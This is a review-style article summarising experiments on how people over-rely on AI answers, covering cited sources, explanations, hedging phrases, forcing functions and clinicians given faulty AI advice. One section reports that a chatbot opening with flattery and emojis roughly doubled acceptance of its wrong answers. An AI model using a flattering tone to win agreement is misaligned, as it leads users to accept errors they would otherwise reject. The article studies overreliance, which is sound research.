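Sources alone gave the highest accuracy when Theta was right half the time. Suppose the system is right with probability *p*, and people respond to each version as they did here. Their accuracy is then

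sources only: 0.734*p* + 0.318(1 − *p*)

both: 0.799*p* + 0.231(1 − *p*)

Accuracy is the same with sources only as with both sources and an explanation when *p*, the share of the system's answers that are right, is about 0.57. Above that, accuracy is higher with both, because people reject fewer right answers. With a system that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would be about 69% with sources only and 74% with both.

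Accepting every answer would give 90%. The calculation is too pessimistic about real use because the right answers in this experiment sounded wrong to most people, and users asking ordinary questions would probably reject fewer right answers. The experiment is better evidence of which way explanations and sources push people than of how often users accept a typical chatbot's mistakes.

### Most people never opened a source

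Each participant had four answers with links, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Of the rest, 33 clicked in one task, 18 in two, 23 in three and 45 in all four. Overall, participants opened a source for about 26% of these answers.

People who clicked did better:

| | Correct with no links shown | Correct with links, none opened | Correct with links, at least one opened |
|---|---|---|---|
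| Theta was right | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| Theta was wrong | 19.5% | 24.2% | 37.0% |

Clicking may not have caused the higher accuracy, because people chose whether to click. The 45 people who clicked every time account for 180 of the 318 tasks in which anyone opened a source, so the comparison is largely between them and everyone else. They may have been more careful or better informed to begin with. People may also have clicked because they already doubted the answer. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign some people to read the sources, leave the rest free to ignore them, and compare the two groups.

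Reading the sources probably helped some people. Participants spent about twice as long on tasks where they opened a source (2.1 minutes against 1.1), and 45 of them wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the sources. But even when participants opened a source, they accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

The middle column shows that when Theta was wrong, even people who ignored the links did slightly better than people who had no links, although that difference could be due to chance. A later paper suggests that the links may have helped by looking credible. That alone can't explain the main result, because links that look credible should also make a wrong answer more convincing.

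The link text may partly explain the results. Participants saw full web addresses, some of which pointed to the correct answer. For Theta's incorrect answer that scuba divers couldn't reach a sunken city off Jamaica, one link led to a diving shop's travel page about the city. For its correct answer that human brains have shrunk, one address contained that claim almost word for word. The researchers didn't test whether people noticed such clues, but anyone who did could have caught a mistake without clicking. A product that shows its sources as small numbers or icons would remove these clues.

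#### Clicking outside the experiment

People say they check more than this. Warren and colleagues, who ran the chatbot screenshot experiment, also surveyed 1,000 US AI users, and only 39 said they never verify AI's answers. One of the most common methods was looking things up online, which Kim's participants weren't allowed to do, so some of the 189 might have checked in their own way at home.

In ordinary use, though, people seem to open sources even less often. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on one of the first three cited links. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, ChatGPT had the highest click rate of the systems tested, at about 12%. Many searches don't call for checking, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Kim's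 26%. But if sources help only when people open them, the benefit is likely to be smaller outside the experiment.

### When the evidence is easier to reach

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), by a different team with the same lead researcher, put the evidence inside the task window. The 208 participants each judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, and four of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents for each claim without leaving the page. This time, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

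Participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a far wider gap than in Kim's experiment. Explanations again led people to check less. Among people who saw no real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Yet the explanations didn't detectably lead people to accept more wrong verdicts.

This is evidence against a simple rule that explanations cause overreliance. These explanations quoted the evidence and described how it affected the verdict, which may have made bad reasoning easier to spot. People accepted 39.5% of the wrong verdicts with one type of explanation, 32.1% with the other and 35.5% with neither. But each group had only about 70 people, so the experiment isn't precise enough to rule out an effect like Kim's.

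Rejection was also easier in this task because participants could say that the claim needed more research, while Kim's participants had to choose an answer. That option is sensible for a fact-checker, but participants could use it to avoid a wrong verdict without knowing the right one. They also failed to accept about a quarter of the right verdicts.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put just under half of South Americans in Brazil. Another included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. The third described the platypus as the only mammal that doesn't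 give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas lay eggs.

Even when the explanation contradicted the wrong answer it came with, people accepted the answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The explanations were only a paragraph long and needed no special knowledge. Some people clearly noticed the contradiction, including one who wrote back to Theta that "213 isn't two thirds of 430".

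The researchers found the contradictions in text that ChatGPT had written, rather than creating them or assigning them at random, and all of them belonged to three questions. People may simply have been more likely to know something about Brazil's population than about the other topics. A fairer test would show everyone the same wrong answer, with a contradictory explanation for half of them and a consistent one for the rest.

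In the combined published figures, people accepted 73.2% of wrong answers that had no explanation, only 3.5 percentage points more than when the explanation was contradictory. That difference could easily be due to chance. Contradictions may therefore mostly cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation, rather than make people more sceptical than they would be with no explanation.

A contradiction in an explanation is a useful warning when someone spots it, but its absence is little evidence that the answer is right. Theta's other nine explanations for wrong answers had no contradictions. A developer could also train a model to remove contradictions from its explanations without making its answers more accurate.

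### Wrong answers with agreeable sources

Kim and colleagues wrote that their sources were all real and relevant, and tended to be accurate. This matters because readers can only use a source to catch a mistake if something in it conflicts with the answer.

To get links for the wrong answers, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, why each wrong answer was correct, and randomly picked three of the five to ten links it returned. Some of the pages contradicted the answer anyway, and others only covered the same subject. For the question of whether everyone is born with fingerprints, the right answer (no) linked to articles about people who have none because of a rare genetic condition. Judging by their addresses, the links for the wrong answer led to general pages about fingerprints, including one on why no two are alike. Someone could read three accurate pages like these without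 learning that some people are born without fingerprints.

A system that kept only the pages agreeing with its answer would make this much more common. Suppose people open the sources for 25% of wrong answers, the sources contradict 60% of those answers, and readers notice the conflict 80% of the time. They would then catch 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 12%, of the wrong answers this way. If the system leaves out every page that disagrees, the 60% falls to zero, and opening the links would not reveal the mistake. Reading the sources might even make people more certain, as in the credibility example, where only three of the ten pages were shown and all three supported answer A.

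Nobody in Kim's experiment saw sources chosen in this way. The closest evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, they saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own answer. They had to rate whether each passage supported the AI's answer, so the sources were harder to skip than in Kim's experiment. The passages also had no publisher's name, so the doctors couldn't defer to a familiar one.

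Overall, the system raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%: 110 answers changed from wrong to right, and 23 from right to wrong. The effect depended largely on whether the doctor thought at least one passage supported the system's answer.

| Situation | No passage seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, system right: doctor switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
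| Doctor right, system wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Relying on supportive passages was a good policy for the doctors on average. On questions rated by three doctors, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supportive passage, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But the policy failed when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such passages may be about the right disease or drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question.

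The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The study also can't show that the passages caused doctors to switch answers, because the researchers didn't control which passages seemed supportive. Doctors rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, and those who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support for the system's. Chanda and colleagues propose testing for a causal effect by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, and with no passages.

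The results also depend on the answer key, which is questionable for one of Kim's 12 questions, whether our eyes have more than a million moving parts. The official answer is yes, but Theta's explanation for it includes the caveat that the individual components "may not be a moving part per se". The "wrong" explanation, based on the muscles that turn the eye, is that there are far fewer than a million, which seems at least as reasonable. One of the links under that answer had "over 2 million working parts" in its address. A participant who changed their mind because of it would have counted as avoiding overreliance, even though the official answer may not be true.

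### Why invented citations can still raise trust

Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim's participants had to decide whether to use it. Trust and use can change in opposite directions, so Li and Aral's finding that references raise trust about as much when one link is bad need not conflict with Kim's result.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to wrong answers that had no explanation raised people's average rating of how well the answers were justified from 2.8 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, but lowered acceptance of those answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. From the ratings alone, the researchers might have concluded that sources made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

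Links can raise the average rating of a wrong answer while reducing the number of people who accept it, because people use links differently. Suppose ten people read a wrong answer. Eight glance at the links without opening them and rate the answer more highly, while two find a page that contradicts the answer and reject it. If the links were invented, these eight would react in much the same way. The other two would find a dead or irrelevant page. That might make them suspicious, as the lower trust among people who checked citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues would suggest, but it wouldn't tell them the right answer.

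Kim and colleagues expect that bad sources would not help and could do harm by making answers look more trustworthy. Their experiment can't confirm this because it had no broken or invented links. To test it, researchers would need to have people answer questions with good, irrelevant or invented links, and record both their trust and their final answers.

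## AI search and AI advice that contain errors

In the Theta experiment, people judged trivia answers that the researchers had prepared. Other researchers have asked people to make practical decisions, such as choosing a car or diagnosing a patient, and observed what happened when the AI was wrong.

### Choosing a car

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 Americans to imagine running an urban delivery service. In each of five tasks, participants had to choose which of two sport utility vehicles had more cargo space for its length, so every task had a correct answer. The researchers randomly gave people either a search engine that returned links from Microsoft's Bing or a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The tool answered directly, without links, and couldn't hold a conversation.

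The first four tasks compared popular cars and were easy for the tool. For the fifth, the researchers picked the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, which the tool often got wrong. The tool tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, so the roomier car looked smaller.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
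| Correct, four routine tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct, task the model often got wrong | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The difference on the routine tasks could be due to chance. People with the language model worked about twice as fast on those tasks, with no detectable drawback.

Of the 51 people who used the language model, 27 received a wrong answer. None of them noticed the mistake, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 (47%) chose correctly because the model had given them correct information. Among people who sent a single query, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the instructions, while those who got a right answer tended to have reworded it. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all got correct information, presumably because they asked for one measurement at a time.

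Both groups rated their tool's reliability about equally, so the people who received a wrong answer apparently never found out it was wrong. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes a labelling experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The people who received a wrong answer could have run a second query with little effort, but they had no reason to think they needed one.

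Whether the faster tool is worth using depends on how often it is wrong. If one comparison in ten were like the fifth task, people with the language model would save about three hours over 100 decisions and make about two more wrong choices. The time saved could justify the extra errors when settling an argument, but not when buying a fleet of vans.

The experiment took place in spring 2023. A current system could look up the cargo space and link to the page, but it could still make the same kind of mistake, because the seats-up figure is a real measurement of something slightly different from what the user asked for.

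### Colouring the doubtful numbers

In the second experiment, 120 people used a language model for three comparisons, the last of which was likely to produce a wrong answer. One group saw plain text, another saw numbers in red when the model had low confidence in them, and a third also saw the remaining numbers in green.

The colours came from the probabilities that a language model calculates as it writes. If the model gave the "47" in "47.2 cubic feet" a probability of 50% or less, the number turned red. The researchers had to use an older model, GPT-3, because OpenAI didn't provide these probabilities for GPT-3.5.

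On the third comparison, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red only, and 58% with red and green. The colours worked mainly by getting people to search again. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports an average of 2.2 queries with plain text, 3.0 with red only, and 3.6 with red and green.

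Among people who asked for the whole comparison in their first query, 2 of 19 in the plain group sent a meaningful follow-up when the answer was wrong, compared with 15 of 31 in the coloured groups. On the previous task, where the answers were mostly right, the figures were 2 of 19 and 5 of 24. The colours therefore increased checking mostly where people needed it. They had no clear effect on how reliable people thought the tool was, whereas the orange highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment lowered trust in answers that nobody had to act on.

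The experiment's design favoured the colour highlighting. The researchers supplied GPT-3 with the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task, so a second query usually fixed the error. Outside the experiment, the model might repeat its mistake. The researchers also chose a case where the model's confidence in the wrong number was low. A model can also be wrong with high confidence, and green highlighting would then make its mistake look more reliable. Even so, more than 40% of the participants who saw the colours chose the wrong car.

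### A friendly chatbot and a web search button

Participants in the car experiment had either a language model or a search engine, but most people can use both. In NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, 1,503 Americans used ChatGPT or Google to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks, and could also visit other websites. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), which cites what appears to be the same study, reports that the ChatGPT users visited fewer websites but made choices that were no worse.

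Yazan and colleagues then tested what happens when the chatbot is wrong and people can easily search the web. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared beside an answer, with links, from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to see Google's results for the question, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

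Half of the participants, chosen at random, used a neutral chatbot. The other half used a warm chatbot, whose answers had the same content but opened with "Amazing question!", included emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

People still relied on the chatbot even though 87% of them messaged it or opened another page at least once. The odds that someone answered correctly were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. For example, a person with a 30% chance of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong would have had about a 77% chance when it was right.

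Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites (those without AI) for all six questions, and 63 opened them for none. People were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong. Those who said they trusted chatbots in general opened fewer outside sources but were more likely to send the chatbot another message, often in effect asking it to check itself. However, the researchers asked people about trust after the task, so the task may have influenced the trust they reported.

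People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. People who knew terms such as "hallucination" (false information that a model makes up) did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check more often.

A warm tone roughly doubled the odds that someone agreed with a chatbot's wrong answer. If 40% of people accepted the answer from the neutral chatbot, about 58% would accept it from the warm one. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the answers, only seven people mentioned the tone, and four of those counted it as a reason to distrust the chatbot.

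Yazan and colleagues emphasise the chatbot's wrong answers because warmth had a statistically significant effect on agreement only for those (*p* = 0.030). But the effect was almost as large for right answers (*p* = 0.057), so a friendly tone probably makes people agree more in general. Warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right. The questions had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

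### Does a second AI help?

People who opened more pages from other AI tools, including Google's AI summaries, answered more questions correctly. The number of ordinary web pages they opened was unrelated to their accuracy. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest that checking with another AI could be an alternative to web search, but their further analysis gives little support for this.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer six questions. Ana asks a second chatbot about all six and gets five right, while Ben asks about only one and gets three right. If the second chatbot helps, Ben should do better on the question where he used it than on the other five. The researchers made this comparison within each person and found no relationship between using a second chatbot and answering correctly. The correlation came entirely from differences between people. Those who consult several AI tools may be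 more careful or better at judging answers.

The correlation was also clear only when the first chatbot was right. Other AI tools may have reassured people about right answers without helping them much to notice wrong ones. This is plausible because the researchers chose questions that chatbots and AI summaries tend to get wrong.

These results don't prove that second opinions are useless. People probably look further when they find a question hard, and they get more hard questions wrong, which could hide a real benefit. The same applies to web search, and the test was also unusually hard for it. Yazan and colleagues wrote most of the questions around facts on which websites disagree, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. One wrong answer was that Venezuela has more plant species than Colombia, and a Wikipedia page agreed with it, so a person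 who checked carefully could become more certain of the mistake.

The extension recorded which pages people opened but not what the pages contained. Many potential participants also dropped out when they learned they had to install it, so those who stayed may not be typical.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, found that doctors who had taken a course on AI still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors. Doctors know enough to spot some bad advice, and the course might have been expected to help them spot more.

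The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour AI course. It covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025). Each doctor then diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group received suggestions without errors. For the other, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients. NEJM Clinician, a medical publication, reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the suggestions. Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

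Doctors who received AI advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to the newsletter writer Patel. The difference is 11.6 points, but the reported loss is 14, presumably because of a statistical adjustment. The accuracy of the doctors' top diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice the average, or 23 to 28 points.

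Patel attributes the loss to exposure to AI, but both groups could use ChatGPT. The trial compares bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the group that received it. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it didn't solve the problem.

#### How much experience protects

The clearest figures on the effect of experience come from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

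| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong. The exact figures are uncertain because the study had only 27 radiologists, split into three groups.

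*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, found that experience seemed to reduce reliance on AI, while time pressure increased it. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior doctors will catch the AI's errors, particularly when they are in a hurry.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A classification analysis could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But because the analysis tested for systematic differences between the groups' notes, it could easily miss cases where a doctor occasionally accepted a wrong diagnosis.

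#### A traffic light for each case

In a follow-up trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to warn doctors about the errors, as reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained to use AI suggestions from a newer version, ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models.

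The doctors with the ratings scored significantly higher, but they received both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the mistake. They may be better at detecting errors that researchers inserted than errors that language models tend to make, which they could make too.

### When "I'm not sure" helps

Most chatbots have no traffic light, but their answers can include words of doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such phrases on 404 Americans, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw an AI answer to each question, four right and four wrong, and could also search the web. Some of these researchers later ran the Theta experiment.

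In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw only answers without these phrases. The researchers chose at random which answers had the phrases, so the phrases gave no information about which answers were wrong.

| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
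|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |

(People without AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% is how often they reached the same answer on their own.)

Answers that expressed doubt in the first person made people clearly more accurate than plain answers did. Impersonal doubt produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance. Neither group was more accurate than people without AI, partly because this AI was wrong half the time. On questions the AI got right, people given plain answers scored 88.5% and people without AI scored 77.9%. On questions it got wrong, the scores were 33.0% and 64.7%. At these rates, plain answers would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time.

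#### Less overreliance or just less use

A phrase that makes people reject wrong answers reduces overreliance, unless it also makes them reject right answers about as often, in which case it only reduces use. An exploratory analysis compares answers with and without a phrase within each group.

| Phrase | Correct when the AI was right: without phrase | With phrase | Correct when the AI was wrong: without phrase | With phrase |
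|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

The impersonal phrase increased the share of wrong answers that people rejected by 15.2 percentage points, but it also increased the share of right answers they rejected by 11.7 points. The first-person phrase had a better balance, with increases of 8.4 points for wrong answers and 3.0 points for right ones.

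If answers with a first-person phrase are right with probability *p*, the phrase changes accuracy on those answers by 8.4(1 − *p*) − 3.0*p* points, which is zero when *p* is about 0.74. The break-even point for the impersonal phrase is about 0.57. If a system is right 90% of the time and adds the first-person phrase at random, accuracy on those answers falls by about two points. If it adds the phrase only to answers that are right half the time, accuracy rises by nearly three points. Stated uncertainty therefore reduces overreliance with little loss of accuracy when it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

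This calculation may leave out a wider benefit. When the AI gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, people in the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw the AI express doubt. Seeing doubt in some answers may have made people warier of the rest, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate statistical models.

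Part of the effect came from extra checking. People in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers with the phrase and 23% of those without it. But such self-reports can be unreliable. People with AI answers said they used the linked sources about two thirds of the time, while click records show they opened one only about a third of the time. Some may have counted reading the links' titles as using the sources.

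The first-person phrases also made people less keen to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 with plain answers), although they rated it about equally trustworthy. Giving up the system would have been sensible in this experiment, since people without AI were faster and more accurate. If a system is usually right, giving it up would make people less accurate.

How confidently an answer is worded greatly affects how much people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 88% that began "I'm sure it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people still agreed with 73% of the answers that began with first-person doubt, perhaps because a full paragraph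 with links followed the phrase.

Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models' expressions of confidence and doubt matched their accuracy poorly. A developer who wants a chatbot to express doubt would first need to measure how often its hedged answers are right. If 90% of them are right, the hedging will mostly discourage people from relying on correct answers.

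## Designs that make people check

Designers can change what people do before they accept an answer, instead of changing how the answer is worded. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that interrupts a quick judgement and gets people to think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation.

### Answer first, wait or ask

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on a nutrition task. People saw a photo of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested swaps. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else, a mistake people could catch by comparing its list with the photo.

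In the simple designs, the AI's suggestion appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people either answered first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. Each of the 199 participants used two designs chosen at random, and some worked without AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed it on which ingredient to remove | n/a | 64% | 48% |
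| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Overreliance fell by 16 points on the choice of what to remove. On the full decision it fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people whom the designs forced to stop and think still did far worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably.

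The forcing designs also did nothing for overall accuracy, apparently because they cost people some right answers. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 67% of the time with forcing. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions and a loss of about five on the rest nearly cancel out. With an AI that was right more than about 80% of the time, the loss would be bigger than the gain. (These estimates use rounded averages, so they are rough.)

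Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings support this only weakly. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), but the drops in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. People who trusted the system more also did worse when it was wrong, but that could mean that trusting people follow bad advice.

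The benefits varied with *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the half of participants who scored higher on this measure got both choices right 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%. The lower half went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both halves improved by about 20 points on the choice of what to remove. The upper half also trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

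Forcing people to think about every answer wastes effort on the correct ones, so some researchers do this selectively. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forced pauses when a user's trust was high reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. The study also tried to stop users with low trust from dismissing good advice by showing them a ten-second "AI is thinking" message, but this did not help.

The kind of thinking a design prompts also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Some first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't add to mental effort. Doing both brought no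 extra benefit and may have been worse. People thought the what-if questions were more helpful, however, so a company that chose between these designs by asking its users would probably pick a less effective one.

Many studies of reliance also use a forcing design. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before they saw the AI's advice, which is one of Buçinca's three designs. Real answer systems show the answer straight away, so people may overrely on them more than those studies suggest.

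### When checking is worth the effort

People may also skip checking because it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

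In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to overreliance. In large ones (50 squares by 50) it reduced overreliance, because solving a maze that size alone is slow, while following a line is fairly quick. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

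These explanations are quite different from Theta's because a person can verify a route just by looking at it. A paragraph about Brazil's population adds new claims that also need checking, so it can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. This may be why explanations helped in the mazes and tended to mislead people in the trivia experiment. The maze experiment also made the AI's mistakes easier to catch, since the highlighted route always exposed them and participants had practised with feedback.

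The reasoning behind the experiments can be written as a simple rule. If an answer is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong answer costs *L*, and a check costs *c*, then a check that always catches the error pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and each wrong one wastes 30 minutes of the user's time. A perfect check saves 0.10 × 30 = 3 minutes on average, so it is worth doing only if it takes less than 3 minutes.

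Real checks are imperfect. If a check catches a share *d* of the wrong answers but also makes the user reject a share *f* of the right ones, and either mistake costs *L*, its value is

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*

With the same error rate and loss, a check that catches half of the wrong answers but rejects 5% of the right ones is worth 1.5 − 1.35 = 0.15 minutes, or nine seconds. Rejecting even a small share of right answers can cancel the benefit of checking, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones.

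Better models make checking less worthwhile. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the value of a perfect check falls from 3 minutes to 18 seconds. Now suppose a check takes 2 minutes. With the worse model, a user with 1,000 answers should check them all, and catches all 100 errors. With the better model, checking no longer pays, so the user stops and all 10 errors get through. The better model therefore leaves more unnoticed errors than the worse one did. The user still comes out ahead, losing 300 minutes to mistakes instead of spending 2,000 on checks. But if someone else pays for the mistakes, such as a patient or a reader, that person was safer with the worse model and a careful user. (This follows from the rule. The maze experiments didn't test it, since the AI's accuracy stayed the same.)

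Some remedies also follow from the rule. Higher stakes justify longer checks. At a 1% error rate, a mistake that costs 30 hours is worth 18 minutes of checking. A design can also make the check quicker, as the highlighted route did, or show people where to look. Suppose a system with the same 1% error rate flags 5% of its answers, and those contain half of its errors. The flagged answers are then wrong 10% of the time, and a 2-minute check is worth the time again. The red numbers in the car experiment worked much like this.

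### A copilot that asks questions

Another option is to teach people how to check. For *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that coached people in evaluating sources but did not answer their question. In their preregistered experiment, 261 people searched the web to decide whether a treatment works: antioxidants for female subfertility, melatonin for jet lag, or traction for lower back pain. According to systematic reviews, only melatonin works.

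One group saw ordinary links, and 65.9% of them answered correctly. A second group also saw a summary from an AI that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer if anyone asked the medical question directly, and 43.2% answered correctly. A third group had the same kind of summary plus the copilot, and 52.2% answered correctly.

The wrong summary clearly did harm. The researchers write that the copilot brought people back to the level of the links group, because the remaining difference missed their strict significance threshold (*p* = 0.043, against 0.0125). That reading is generous, since the copilot group was still almost 14 points behind. The reported tests don't compare the copilot with the summary alone, and a rough calculation suggests that its nine-point advantage over the summary could easily be due to chance. The copilot may therefore have helped a little or not at all.

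Of the 92 people who had the copilot, 89 talked to it, for about three minutes on average in a study meant to last seven. Most did so before searching, and many then seem to have had little patience left for the search results. Only 42% of the copilot group opened a result, compared with 64% of those with the summary alone and 85% of those with just links. People who opened a result were right more often (62% against 40%), but this may be partly because more of them were in the group without a wrong summary.

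The copilot was also limited because it had no access to what people searched for or found, so it couldn't alert them when a page contradicted the summary. The search results leaned towards "yes", although the right answer was no for two of the three treatments. Extracts that gave only a positive answer were about twice as common as those that gave only a negative one, and when people's first click went to one of these two kinds, it went to a positive one 97% of the time.

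Many people just wanted an answer. One told the copilot, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Others liked being made to think, but a single session can't show whether they would search better the following week.

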